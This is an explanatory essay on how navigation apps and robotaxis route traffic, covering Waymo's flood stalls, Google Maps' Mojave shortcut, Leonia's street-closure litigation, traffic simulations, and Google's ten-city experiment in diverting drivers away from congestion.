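The cars had the opposite problem in San Francisco on 18 November, when a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get past, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Stopping kept the Waymo out of the flood but left the drivers behind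 it worse off. A human driver who refused to go on would probably have tried to move out of the way.

One passenger described spending an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. The following Monday, Waymo suspended all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m., ahead of further storms, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026).

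Waymo also filed two recalls that month that were unrelated to floods. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered cars that entered closed freeway lanes and cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California's motor vehicle department had already barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into construction zones, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

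### When no driver can refuse the route

Map companies rely on drivers to check routes against the road and catch mistakes. After a wrong-way crash in England killed two women, a coroner raised concerns about satnav instructions at the junction. Google (2024) replied that it was unclear whether Google Maps had been involved. It said it was working on clearer audio guidance for the junction, but that "users must always obey road signs and traffic signals".

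Knudsen could see that the left-hand lane was moving, but she could not act on it. In a Waymo, the car's software judges road conditions, and remote staff help when it gets stuck. A storm creates many requests for help at once. In San Francisco, staff needed half an hour to move one stranded car to the side of the street, and the passenger whose car kept pulling over said he could no longer reach support. The Chronicle recalled a power cut in the city a year earlier, when 1,600 Waymos stalled after requests for human confirmation overwhelmed the company.

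Human drivers are not especially good at refusing, though. Barake and the driver of the van on the Banas could both have turned back. On the morning the Waymos stalled, San Francisco firefighters rescued two people trapped in cars by floodwater, according to Barmann. A taxi company can also withdraw its whole fleet before a storm, whereas Google cannot keep its map users at home. Driverless cars therefore replace many separate human judgements with a few central ones, so a correct decision protects every passenger but a wrong one exposes every car to the same fault.

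### A shortcut through the Mojave

An app can also give many drivers the same bad advice at once. On Sunday 19 November 2023, the day after a Formula One race in Las Vegas, Google Maps offered some people driving home from the city to California a shortcut along a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Pujol (2026) retells the episode in *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* and puts the damage at $5,000 in the headline.

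One of the travellers, Shelby Easler, told SFGATE that a dust storm had slowed Interstate 15, the main road to Los Angeles, and that the app's alternative was supposed to save about 50 minutes. That route turned into a dirt track with a long line of cars on it. A driver coming back told her group that the track was washed out further on. Google apologised and said it no longer sent traffic between Las Vegas and Barstow along those roads.

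A traffic jam can make a bad track look like the faster route. Suppose a stretch of highway normally takes 40 minutes, and the app estimates 60 minutes for a 20-mile track that avoids it, assuming a speed of 20 miles an hour. On most days the app wouldn't suggest the track. If a storm adds 70 minutes to the highway, the track appears to save 50 minutes. But an ordinary car that can manage only 8 miles an hour on the track would take two and a half hours, if it got through at all.

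The 20-mile-an-hour estimate could be based on accurate probe data. People who use desert tracks tend to drive vehicles built for them, so their speeds can overstate how fast a family car would go.

Google Maps' preference against dirt roads can fail when the highway is badly delayed. In the example, a 30-minute penalty makes the track count as 90 minutes, still less than the highway's 110. The penalty would keep drivers off the track in moderate jams but not in severe ones, when the most people are looking for another route. A hard constraint against unverified tracks would keep drivers off them however bad the jam became, but it would need an exception for people who live along them.

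### How one recommendation makes a convoy

Drivers in the same jam ask for a route at about the same time and get much the same one. Suppose 1,200 cars an hour pass the turn-off to a track, 40% of the drivers use the app, and half of those accept the shortcut. Four cars a minute then join the track. If the first driver takes 45 minutes to reach a washed-out section, about 180 cars are already following by then. Turning round is difficult because the track may be only one car wide.

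Live traffic data would correct the mistake slowly. The first cars may move well on the early, smoother miles, which confirms the estimate, and phones that lose their signal further on can't send data showing that the cars have stopped. The convoy is also misleading, because a driver who sees fifty cars ahead has good reason to think the road goes through, although most of those drivers may be following the same advice.

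A system-optimal app with the same mistaken segment cost might have sent fewer cars down the track to avoid crowding it, but it would still have sent some.

An app could limit the damage by withholding a little-used track from most drivers until a few ordinary cars had got through. Those first drivers would be testing the road for everyone else, probably without knowing it. It would be fairer to check the track using past trips or aerial photographs before offering it to anyone.

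A similar sequence happened on a smaller scale in Kerala in 2023. Three men were following Google Maps to the hill resort of Munnar when their car fell into a 30-foot trench dug for a new bridge. South First reported that six more people arrived on the same route minutes after the men were rescued, and that local people turned them back.

### Roads that a car cannot use

Map data often include a road but not which vehicles can use it. Kerala's police reminded drivers to select the right vehicle in the app, because a car can't take every road that a motorcycle can. But the "car" setting doesn't specify whether the car has four-wheel drive or how high it sits off the ground. OpenStreetMap, a free map maintained by volunteers, lets editors grade a road's smoothness by the vehicles that can use it, from roller skates to tractors. An editor still has to know the road well enough to grade it, and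 a storm can make the grade out of date.

In 2021 a family of three heading for a hotel near Munnar turned off the main road while using Google Maps and got lost. They drove through tea estates and forest for five hours until their car got stuck in mud, and rescuers took about six hours to reach them. The road they turned onto leads to their destination, so losing their way may have contributed as much to the incident as the original route.

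Popular Science's *Tourists say they got stranded in the Australian wilderness* describes travellers who followed Google Maps onto a remote track in Queensland. A ranger advised people in such regions to follow the signs and use official maps instead. A small town in Western Australia had already put up a sign telling drivers to turn round, after several followed satellite navigation onto unsafe roads.

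Removing one track from the recommendations, as Google did in the Mojave, protects later drivers making the same trip but keeps similar tracks elsewhere in the recommendations. According to Pujol, a sheriff in Arizona again warned drivers about the app in the summer of 2026, nearly three years after Google's apology.

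## Leonia, New Jersey, and traffic on residential streets

An app that sends a driver down a desert track or into floodwater mainly endangers the driver. On residential streets, drivers usually arrive safely and a few minutes sooner, but residents put up with the noise, danger and blocked driveways. In January 2018 Leonia, a New Jersey borough of 1.6 square miles, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour to keep out drivers sent there by apps. The town became a standard example of the harm navigation apps can do, but the state's traffic counts did not support Leonia's account of where the cars came from.

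### Sixty closed streets

Leonia lies next to Interstate 95, about two and a half miles from the George Washington Bridge into New York. For years, commuters had left the highway there and driven through town to the bridge. According to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare*, navigation apps brought more of them and, when the main roads filled up, sent them down side streets. Mayor Judah Zeigler said that about 4,000 cars used to enter Leonia during the morning and evening rush hours, and that the number rose to 12,000 when traffic tied up at the bridge. One resident said it sometimes took her 10 or 15 minutes to back out of her driveway.

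Under the new rules, only residents and people with a destination in Leonia could use the side streets at busy times. Three main roads stayed open to everyone. Residents hung yellow tags in their cars, and drivers who broke the rules risked a $200 fine or, in theory, up to 15 days in jail.

Zeigler said the town had been working with Waze and Google Maps, and that the apps could remove its streets from their routes only if access to those streets was restricted. The ordinance therefore worked largely by changing the apps' routes. By May 2018 police had not fined anyone, but Zeigler said through traffic had returned to the main roads. He gave no traffic counts from before and after the closure, but his claim is plausible because an app that applies the restriction keeps its users off those streets even without police enforcement.

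Waze argued that public roads are for everyone to use. It called "spreading congestion across available public roads, big and small" a universal problem that existed long before GPS apps, though it also applauded Leonia for acting. Sklar's *When Waze clogs the streets, can communities close them to outsiders?* quotes Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner, who likewise asked where towns would "draw the line" on public streets.

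The argument that drivers have a right to use these streets has some merit. People also live along main roads, and Leonia's residents drive through other people's towns. But a right to use a street doesn't settle how many cars an app should send down it. Planners design residential streets for less traffic than main roads, and user-optimal routing doesn't account for this difference unless traffic on the street slows down.

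Fort Lee, the borough between Leonia and the bridge, warned that closing Leonia's streets might push congestion onto its own. Weehawken, another nearby town, adopted similar restrictions. In February, protesters in Leonia said the closure was hurting local businesses.

### The litigation from 2018 to 2022

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove through Leonia every day on her way home to Edgewater, sued the borough on 30 January 2018. She argued in the press that if every town did what Leonia had done, people would have to take a highway to get anywhere. The state's transportation department joined the case against the borough in June.

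The department won on 30 August. In *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, Judge Peter Bariso (2018) explained that a New Jersey town needs the department's approval for any traffic rule that affects a state road. Under state regulations, this includes any rule that applies at an intersection with a state highway or within 500 feet of one. Leonia had closed every street on the eastern side of Grand Avenue, a state road, without approval.

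Zeigler told Fox 5 NY, in *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*, that the town would have had no legal problem if it had left out the streets next to Grand Avenue. In October Bariso rejected the town's request to save the rest of the ordinance. He wrote that the remaining restrictions would cover too few streets to reduce traffic, and that no state law gave towns the power to create "no through" streets.

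Bariso also refused to suspend his ruling while the town tried again. He saw no tangible harm to the residents, who were "simply required to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier". The town had not argued in its motion that delay would cause irreparable harm, so he had little else to consider. Even so, he measured the residents' loss only in travel time, much as a routing algorithm would, and left out the risk to children walking to school, which Zeigler had given as one reason for the closure.

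By then the council had passed replacement ordinances covering about 32 and 23 streets, for nine hours a day. The state's transportation commissioner rejected them as invalid on their face, relying on a 1955 attorney general's opinion. Leonia appealed and won. In March 2020 the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, held in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020) that the commissioner had not done the investigation the law required. She had to review the town's supporting documents and then decide whether the ordinances served safety and the movement of traffic. The judges did not decide whether Leonia could close its streets, and said they were not suggesting any particular outcome.

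The commissioner investigated and refused again in October 2020. Leonia still relied on a traffic report from 1998 and had not supplied the legally required certificate from its municipal engineer. The commissioner also concluded that the closures would create more traffic problems and hazards, and that the town lacked the authority to make them. In April 2022, the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022).

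### What the state counted

In the 2020 decision, the commissioner accepted that Leonia had complicated traffic patterns at peak hours. But she wrote that the department's counts showed these patterns were "not attributable to cut-through traffic exiting the highways" and using local streets to reach the bridge. This is the decision's most important finding. It contradicts the central part of the town's account, and it is the only finding in the dispute that a public authority based on measured traffic and a court then reviewed.

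The town's evidence was weaker. Its 1998 report predates Google Maps and Waze, so it could not show that either app caused the traffic. If the report did describe commuters cutting through, it would suggest that the problem was older than the apps. The mayor cited an increase from 4,000 cars in ordinary rush hours to 12,000 when the bridge was jammed, but some of the extra drivers would have looked for a way around the jam even without an app.

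The court's opinion doesn't publish the counts behind the finding or say when and how the department took them. A roadside counter records how many cars pass but not where they came from. Identifying drivers who leave a highway and head for the bridge requires matching number plates or phone locations at both ends of the town. Counts on ordinary days could also miss the days when the bridge was jammed. The judges did not recalculate anything, because a court must uphold such a decision unless it is arbitrary or lacks fair support in the record.

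The finding doesn't rule out that apps affected traffic in Leonia. Rosa commuted through Leonia daily from a nearby town, and drivers like her could fill its streets without coming off the interstate to reach the bridge. Some of them may have chosen side streets because of an app. But the counts leave Leonia's explanation without good evidence.

Later writers have often repeated that explanation without mentioning the finding. One example is *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* by Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, an earlier version of the Italian simulation study. It describes apps rerouting drivers from congested highways through Leonia's narrow streets.

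Other places have also had trouble proving what changed their traffic. For a 2021 Safe Routes Partnership report, Johnson, Lieberman and colleagues worked with five American communities that suspected navigation systems, and local staff and advocates asked how they could be certain. A spokesman for Los Angeles's transportation department, which received data from Waze, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) that he couldn't name a single reason for an increase in cut-through traffic. The navigation companies know which cars were following their directions but have released little of that data, according to City Monitor.

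### Crashes on Baxter Street

Residents' accounts from Baxter Street, in the Echo Park district of Los Angeles, suggest that diverted traffic can be dangerous. The street has a gradient of about 32%, one of the steepest in the United States, and drivers use it to avoid jams on Glendale Boulevard. In the Los Angeles Times article *On one of L.A.’s steepest streets, an app-driven frenzy of spinouts* (2018), resident Jason Luther described a car that went through his garden and two fences and ended up hanging backwards over his driveway. Another resident, Robbie Adams, said cars had knocked down his garden wall twice and hit his wife's car in their driveway. He said he had seen five or six cars crash into others.

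Residents said that drivers who didn't know the hill stopped partway up and tried to back down while others came up behind them. Near the top, drivers see sky through the windscreen instead of the road. Rain made things much worse. On a 32% slope, a front-wheel-drive car needs a coefficient of friction of about 0.6 at its front tyres to keep climbing. Dry asphalt normally provides that easily, but wet asphalt may not, and then the wheels spin.

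Average speeds would hide much of this danger. If 98 of every 100 cars climb the hill in a minute and two slide back down, the average time across the segment barely changes, and the street still looks like a good shortcut. Adams said residents had asked Waze to stop using Baxter as a shortcut, or at least to mark it as hazardous in wet weather. He said Waze replied that this would mean changing the algorithm in a weird way. Waze already adds penalties for other features routes should avoid, so adding one for very steep streets would not be strange.

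LADOT (2018), the city's transportation department, took the complaints seriously. It said that traffic on Baxter had increased in recent years and that people had reported many crashes and cases of property damage. But it did not say how many crashes there were or name apps as the cause. Everyone the Los Angeles Times columnist spoke to blamed apps most, though a few also thought that newer, wealthier residents drove more and used public transport less.

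### How little is known about crashes

Apart from accounts like these, there is little evidence that traffic diverted by apps causes crashes on local streets. Searches up to December 2026 found no study that counted crashes on such streets before and after apps began sending traffic there.

Recorded crashes are rare on any particular residential street. *Analyzing Residential Speeding Using Connected Vehicle Data* (2026), a study of the area around Charlottesville, Virginia, found reported crashes on only 172 of 4,677 residential road segments, and most of those had just one or two. According to the study, crash records alone would miss many streets where drivers speed dangerously but nobody has yet reported a collision.

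Suppose a street averages one recorded crash every ten years, and app traffic doubles that rate. The expected number of crashes over the next five years is then one, but there is a 37% chance of none. To have a good chance of detecting the doubling, a researcher would need about 45 such streets, with five years of records before the change and five after. The researcher would also have to know which streets received the diverted traffic, and when.

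The lack of studies is therefore weak evidence that the streets are safe. Without them, nobody can say how many people, if any, cut-through traffic from apps has injured. A full account would have to subtract the crashes that the same drivers avoided by leaving the main road.

### Simulated rush hours in three Italian cities

A simulation can compare the same rush hour with and without navigation apps, which no town can do. Cornacchia and colleagues simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS records from 2 to 5% of registered vehicles to estimate where people drive during the busiest hour of the morning. They fed these trips into SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves each car through lanes, junctions and queues. They raised the share of drivers following an app in steps of ten percentage points and ran each step ten times, choosing the app users at random each time.

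The routes came from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom settings. Drivers without an app also looked for a fast route but misjudged how long each road would take. To imitate this, the researchers multiplied each road's travel time by a random number between 1 and 5 before choosing the route.

Route diversity, measured as the number of road segments that at least one car used, rose by about 1% at most while few drivers used an app. It fell once adoption passed a threshold of between 25 and 50%, depending on the city and the service. Compared with no app use, route diversity at full adoption was 12 to 14% lower in Florence, 10 to 14% lower in Rome and 4 to 7% lower in Milan.

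The apps' effect on carbon dioxide emissions depended on how busy the roads were. With light traffic, full adoption cut emissions by 2 to 5% in Florence and 7 to 11% in Milan. With heavy traffic, the benefit for most services stopped growing or shrank between 60 and 80% adoption. Rome reached that point earlier, at 20% for Bing Maps and 40% for Google Maps. The researchers suggest that Rome did worse because the apps sent drivers onto a few major roads that were already full, whereas in Florence they sent drivers onto an arterial road with spare capacity. TomTom's fuel-saving routes followed much the same pattern as its ordinary ones.

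The same pattern appeared on an artificial ten-by-ten grid of identical roads, but only when two streams of traffic crossed. With a single stream, drivers used fewer roads as adoption rose, yet emissions kept falling. This suggests that crowding onto the same roads is harmful mainly at shared junctions.

Leonia complained about traffic on residential streets, but in all three simulated cities the apps moved traffic towards highways and major arterial roads, which make up about 6% of the network. Those roads' share of emissions rose from 18 to 36% in Florence, from 10 to 26% in Milan and from 26 to 34% in Rome. In the simulation, people who live beside main roads lose most, and many quiet streets have less traffic.

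The design may exaggerate that shift. The random factor of up to 5 probably scatters drivers without an app over more back streets than real commuters would use, since people who don't know a shortcut tend to stay on the main road. The results were similar with factors of up to 3 and 7, but drivers without an app also choose at random in those runs.

More importantly, the simulated apps chose routes based on typical traffic and did not react to unexpected jams, when a live app is most likely to send cars through a residential area. Apps may keep drivers on big roads on a normal morning but send them onto side streets when the bridge is jammed. The simulation also did not include crashes, which Cornacchia and colleagues leave to future work.

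### Detours through the Gotthard villages

Villages near the Gotthard road tunnel in Switzerland have a problem closer to Leonia's. When queues form at the tunnel on the A2 motorway, navigation systems send drivers onto the smaller valley road through these villages, where they block buses, deliveries and emergency vehicles. In February 2023, residents gave the canton's government a petition for protective measures with more than 3,000 signatures. The canton has since closed some motorway ramps and lowered speeds on the A2.

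In *Who Breathes the Detour?* (October 2026), Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas estimated how much traffic pollution reaches homes in six of these villages. They simulated traffic on a busy Saturday in July 2024 and a quiet Wednesday that November, calculated each vehicle's exhaust, and modelled how it spread to the houses.

Rerouting seems to have helped in one of their tests. In Schattdorf, the largest of the villages, they let 5% of vehicles every six minutes switch to a faster route if one existed. Nitrogen dioxide at people's homes fell, mostly because a hotspot of polluted streets in the south-west of the village largely disappeared. Raising the share to 10 or 15% made no further difference, because drivers with a faster route available had already taken it.

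The drivers in the test were already in Schattdorf, and rerouting only let them change streets inside it, so the result does not show that sending motorway traffic through a village cleans its air. The result comes from a single run, at 8 p.m. on one day, in a village with several parallel streets. The researchers chose the 5% share because the resulting maps looked plausible, and had no measurements in the valley to check the model against. The model also left out wind and treated all nitrogen oxides from exhausts as nitrogen dioxide.

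The result is compatible with the Italian simulations, where a small share of routed drivers also spread traffic slightly and lowered emissions. In both cases the benefit came from using spare road space near a queue.

By contrast, the detour itself exposed the average resident of Wassen, Gurtnellen and Silenen, where diverted cars pass close to the houses, to substantially more traffic pollution on the busy Saturday than on the weekday. Wassen, where a motorway exit leads into the village, had by far the highest average. In Schattdorf, pollution hardly differed between the two days, because residents' own weekday trips replaced the detour traffic.

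### What a town can do

A town that wants apps to stop sending drivers down a street can make the street slower or remove it from the possible routes. The most direct way to remove it is a legal restriction that appears on the map. Italian cities already limit which cars may enter certain central zones, and Cornacchia and colleagues note that navigation services take these zones into account. Leonia tried a similar restriction without the legal power to impose it. France has gone further by regulating the apps themselves. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* describes a 2022 decree meant to discourage heavy through traffic on secondary roads.

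Turn bans also keep through traffic off residential streets, but more precisely, and towns generally have clearer authority to impose them. A man who lives near Baxter Street proposed banning left turns onto it from 4 to 7 p.m. on weekdays, believing that Waze would then have to drop the shortcut. In May 2018 the city went further and made each half of Baxter one-way, leading away from North Alvarado Street, which crosses it in the middle. Nobody could then drive the whole street or start a climb from either end. The city also banned right turns from Alvarado onto Baxter during the evening rush and promised to send the changes to navigation companies. Residents have to obey the same rules, so their own trips are longer too.

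Kelcie Ralph, a planning professor at Rutgers University, wondered why Leonia had closed its streets instead of slowing the traffic on them. In *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018), she suggested barriers that divert traffic, narrower streets and one-way streets, which would make the route too slow for an app to recommend. These changes need no fines or tags, and passing drivers' phones report the slower speeds automatically. But the changes must physically slow cars. A lower speed limit that drivers ignore would hardly affect the app's estimate, because Waze uses speed limits mainly where it has no speed data from drivers.

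Slowing traffic on a residential street is most effective at deterring commuters when the shortcut saves them little time. Suppose a mile of residential street takes 2.4 minutes at 25 miles an hour and saves a commuter 2 minutes compared with the highway. Speed bumps that slow cars to 13 miles an hour would eliminate that saving. If a crash on the bridge raises the saving to 10 minutes, the town would have to slow cars to less than 5 miles an hour to eliminate it. The bumps would also delay residents and ambulances at midnight, when there is no commuter traffic to deter.

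Temporary closures suit those bad days better. In December 2018, the borough added a clause to its code that lets the mayor, after consulting the police chief, close streets for up to 48 hours when public safety requires it (Borough of Leonia, 2018). The closure would still have to appear in the apps before commuters set out.

Residents have also tried to fool the apps with fake accident reports. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019) quotes Jane Macfarlane, a transport researcher at Berkeley, who dates the first ones to around 2014. A resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, was among those who filed them. Waze has worked to stop the practice, and cars moving smoothly past a supposed crash soon expose a false report. A company that receives many fake reports also has more reason to doubt a true one, such as a resident's warning about a missing bridge.

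All of these measures can push traffic onto other people's streets. If Leonia's streets become slow, the best shortcut may run through Fort Lee, which then has a reason to slow its own streets. Sklar warns that residents could eventually face worse congestion on the main roads, because local streets sometimes relieve them. But Braess's example shows that removing a shortcut sometimes makes everyone's trip faster. A town cannot tell which will happen by looking only at its own streets.

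### Calculating how to repel an app

In *Protective Optimization Technologies*, Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues (2020) formulated this kind of resistance as a mathematical problem. They criticised research on algorithmic fairness for usually relying on the company that runs a system to fix it. Their alternative is a tool that people harmed by a system can use from outside, without the company's cooperation. One of their two main examples concerns credit scoring, and the other is a town that changes its roads so that traffic apps no longer route drivers through it.

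The town knows roughly how the app selects routes, so it can include the app's search for the quickest route in its own planning problem. It looks for the least costly set of changes that makes every route through town at least as slow as staying on the highway. Operations researchers call this network interdiction. If *t* is the present travel time on a road and *d* is the delay the town adds, the sum of *t* + *d* over the roads in each possible shortcut must be at least the highway time *T*.

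In a hypothetical town, drivers can avoid a 15-minute highway trip by taking one of three shortcuts. The first takes 9 minutes, with 4 on Elm Street and 5 on Bridge Road. The second takes 11 minutes, with 6 on Oak Street and the same 5 on Bridge Road. The third takes 12 minutes, all on Mill Lane. Residents make 1,000 trips a day on Bridge Road, 200 each on Elm and Oak, and 100 on Mill Lane. The table compares two plans that raise the travel time of every shortcut to at least 15 minutes.

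| Plan | Delay added to roads | Residents' daily delay |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the shared road | Bridge Road 6 min, Mill Lane 3 min | 6,300 min |
| Slow the side streets | Elm 6 min, Oak 4 min, Mill Lane 3 min | 2,300 min |

Slowing Bridge Road requires less added delay in total, 9 minutes rather than 13, but residents lose almost three times as much time because most of them use it. A real town has far too many possible shortcuts to list, so a computer can start with a few, find the best plan for those, and then search for the quickest route through town under that plan. If that route is still faster than the highway, the computer adds it to the list and starts again. Finding the best plan is fairly easy when the town can add any amount of delay to each road, but it can become very hard on a large network when each change is all or nothing, such as closing a street.

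The answer depends on *T*, which changes with the traffic. A plan designed for a 15-minute highway trip fails when the trip takes 30 minutes, but one designed for 30 minutes would burden residents every day to guard against a few days of heavy traffic. The calculation also includes only what the town chooses to count. If the town counts only its residents' delays and its building costs, the plan that minimizes them may send every commuter through the next town, which can run the same calculation.

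## Google's ten-city experiment in steering traffic away from congestion

A town that turns away through traffic pushes it onto roads the town doesn't control. A company whose app guides drivers across a whole city could try to spread them out, and in 2026 Google reported what it calls the first large real-world test of this. *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions* appeared in *Nature Cities* in June, and Arora and Kreidieh described the study in their July post. For six months, Google Maps steered some drivers in ten American cities away from congested roads. Unlike ordinary user-optimal routing, it chose these drivers' routes partly to benefit other people.

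### Raising the cost of congested roads

The ten cities were Boston, New York, Philadelphia, Atlanta, Miami, Chicago, Salt Lake City, Seattle, San Francisco and Los Angeles. In each, Google picked about 100 road segments with recurring bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic. On test days it increased the penalty its routing algorithm applied to those segments, so that alternatives with similar travel times and road types ranked higher. The recommended route changed for fewer than 2% of observed trips.

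Suppose a highway route takes 20 minutes and an alternative takes 21, and Google adds a 2-minute penalty to a congested segment of the highway. The algorithm now compares 22 with 21 and recommends the alternative. If the alternative takes 25 minutes, the algorithm still recommends the highway. If the algorithm otherwise ranks routes only by travel time, it never recommends a route that it expects to be more than 2 minutes slower than the highway. Google did not say in its post how large a penalty it used.

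Finding the best routes for all drivers jointly would be much harder. In October 2026, Antonov, Chrpa and colleagues still had to shrink the road network before a computer could find good joint routes within ten seconds, and they tested those routes only in simulation (*GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing*). Google kept its usual search for the lowest-weight route and changed about a hundred numbers per city.

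Congestion may not be the best guide to which numbers to change. Xu, Sun and colleagues compared selfish with optimal routing in *The Loss of Efficiency Caused by Agents’ Uncoordinated Routing in Transport Networks* (2014) and found that the most congested roads were not the ones that most needed relief. One likely reason is that a jammed road with no good alternative has to stay busy. They also found that optimal routing would move traffic from a few highways onto neighbouring arterial roads. Google's preference for similar road types limits such shifts. This may reduce the saving, but it helps keep diverted cars off small streets.

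### Why Google switched whole cities on and off

Companies usually test a change to an app by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. That method fails here because diverting some drivers changes the traffic for the rest.

Suppose a trip normally takes everyone 20 minutes. Google diverts a random half of the drivers to a route that takes 20.5 minutes, and the highway, now emptier, takes the others 19.5. The diversion lengthens the first group's trip by half a minute and shortens the second group's by the same amount. Comparing the two groups would show a full minute's delay and no gain, because the comparison includes no trips from a day without diversions.

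Google therefore used a switchback design. On some days it applied the higher routing costs to every trip in a city that would have used the chosen segments, and on others it used ordinary routing. According to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), the researchers collected data on weekdays. With five weekdays in a week, strict daily alternation would test each weekday both ways over two weeks.

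Comparing days has its own weakness because traffic varies with weather, crashes and events. Six months contain about 130 weekdays, or 65 of each kind. If average speed varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5%, the measured difference in one city has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. A 2% improvement would be just large enough to detect, but a 0.5% improvement would be too small.

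To get more out of the data, Google used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effects for all cities and hours together, assuming they are related. Suppose the average gain is 2% and cities typically differ from it by one percentage point. If one city's data show a 5% gain with a standard error of two points, the model lowers the estimate for that city to 2.6%. If the standard error is half a point, the model lowers it only to 4.4%.

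This makes the average more precise and keeps a few lucky weeks in one city from looking like a large gain. It can also hide a loss. In the same example, a city with a noisy 1% loss would get an estimated gain of 1.4%.

Neither the design nor the model can measure slow changes in behaviour. If roads flow better for months, more people may decide to drive, which transport planners call induced demand. These extra trips would appear on test days and ordinary days alike, so the comparison would miss them. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author at the University of California, Berkeley, told SFGate that such a scheme "cannot be too successful" because new drivers would then cancel the gain. He said this was why the researchers made only marginal changes.

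### What changed on the roads

Arora and Kreidieh report that the targeted segments had a median speed increase of about 2% across cities and a fall of 0.5 to 1.0% in fuel consumption rates. Speeds rose by about 0.35% over all affected segments, including those that took the diverted cars, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. SFGate reported the biggest effect in cities such as Los Angeles, where Google targeted highways and speeds on them rose by about 4.6%. It also reported a 0.7% fall in travel times, which presumably covers more than the targeted segments, since driving 2% faster over a fixed stretch cuts the time by about 2%.

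These gains are small for any one driver. If a 20-minute trip becomes 0.35% faster, the driver saves about 4 seconds. In a city with a million such trips a day, the savings would add up to nearly 1,200 hours.

Moving a few cars can help because delay rises steeply on crowded roads. Engineers often estimate travel time as *t*₀[1 + 0.15(*x*/*c*)⁴], where *t*₀ is the time on an empty road, *x* is the traffic and *c* is the road's practical capacity. In this formula, removing 2% of the cars from a road carrying 20% more than its capacity cuts the travel time by 1.8%, while increasing the traffic on a half-full road by 2% lengthens the trip by less than 0.1%.

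New York's congestion toll provides separate evidence of this steepness. Since January 2025, car drivers have paid $9 to enter the central business district during the day. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Google's, found that the toll raised speeds there by 11% and that small reductions in traffic produced large gains in speed.

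The climate benefit is less certain. Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year. SFGate put the annual saving at about 1,000 metric tons, equal to the emissions of some 200 vehicles. Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, also gives about 1,000 tons per city. Even thousands of tons would be a tiny saving for a city with millions of cars.

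### What happened to the diverted drivers

Google's post gives no separate results for the drivers Google diverted. It reports speeds on roads, and traffic on a road can speed up while a diverted driver's trip takes longer. For example, a 10-mile route at 30 miles an hour takes 20 minutes, and a 14-mile route at 40 miles an hour takes 21. A driver diverted from the first to the second travels faster but covers four extra miles and arrives a minute later.

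This probably explains why press accounts seem to conflict with Google's. Slashdot's headline mentions a longer way, and Smith (2026) refers to slower routes in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*. Google says the alternatives have similar travel times. A route can cover more miles in a similar time, and in Atlanta the experiment moved traffic from a central highway to roads mostly around the edge of the city.

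Roepel goes further and says the travel times were equal, which is unlikely to be true of every trip. The ordinary algorithm already recommends the route it ranks best, so unless two routes tie, a diverted driver gets one it ranked lower. The expected loss may have been only seconds, and part of it may have reflected factors other than time, but Google has not published its size.

Extra distance also affects fuel use. If a car burns 1% less fuel per mile on a route that is 3% longer, it burns about 2% more fuel overall. The post does not explain whether the emissions estimate includes the extra miles.

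Arora and Kreidieh conclude that coordination can bring gains that "benefit all road users". Their published results support only the narrower claim that traffic improved on average. They write that roads around the edge kept higher average speeds while carrying more vehicles. This could happen if the jam had been backing up onto those roads, but the post doesn't include separate speeds for them. People who live beside those roads got more traffic, whether or not it flowed well.

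Google could answer much of this with data it already has. It can calculate which trips on an ordinary day the modified algorithm would have rerouted. It could then compare their door-to-door times with those of similar trips that it did divert on test days. The same comparison would show how many extra miles the diversions added and which types of road they used.

Crash risk would be harder to measure. Driving extra miles gives people more chances to crash, while a less crowded road might be safer or might allow higher speeds. The post reports no crash results. Crashes are so rare that six months of diverting fewer than 2% of trips would probably reveal only a very large change in risk.

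### Consent, ethical review and the cities

Smith complains in the headline that drivers did not consent. SFGate asked Google whether it had told the drivers or the city authorities about the study. Google declined to comment, so it is not publicly known whether anyone outside the project knew.

Roepel points out that users could still choose any of the displayed routes. That protects them, especially if the app showed accurate arrival times for each one. But most people accept the first suggestion because they assume the app chose it for their benefit. A driver who doesn't know that this is no longer true has little reason to look at the alternatives.

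Some readers online asked whether an ethics board had reviewed the experiment, and one believed federal law required a review. The main federal rules on human research apply mostly to studies that federal agencies conduct or fund, so a company testing its own product often needs no approval. Universities usually have their own requirements, which could matter here because Bayen works at one. Neither Google's post nor the press reports mention a review.

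A board might well have approved the study without individual consent. American rules allow this when the risk is minimal and asking everyone would make the research impractical. A one-minute delay is a minimal risk for nearly all trips. The board would probably have wanted to know whether the alternative roads were as safe, and whether Google excluded urgent trips, such as those to a hospital.

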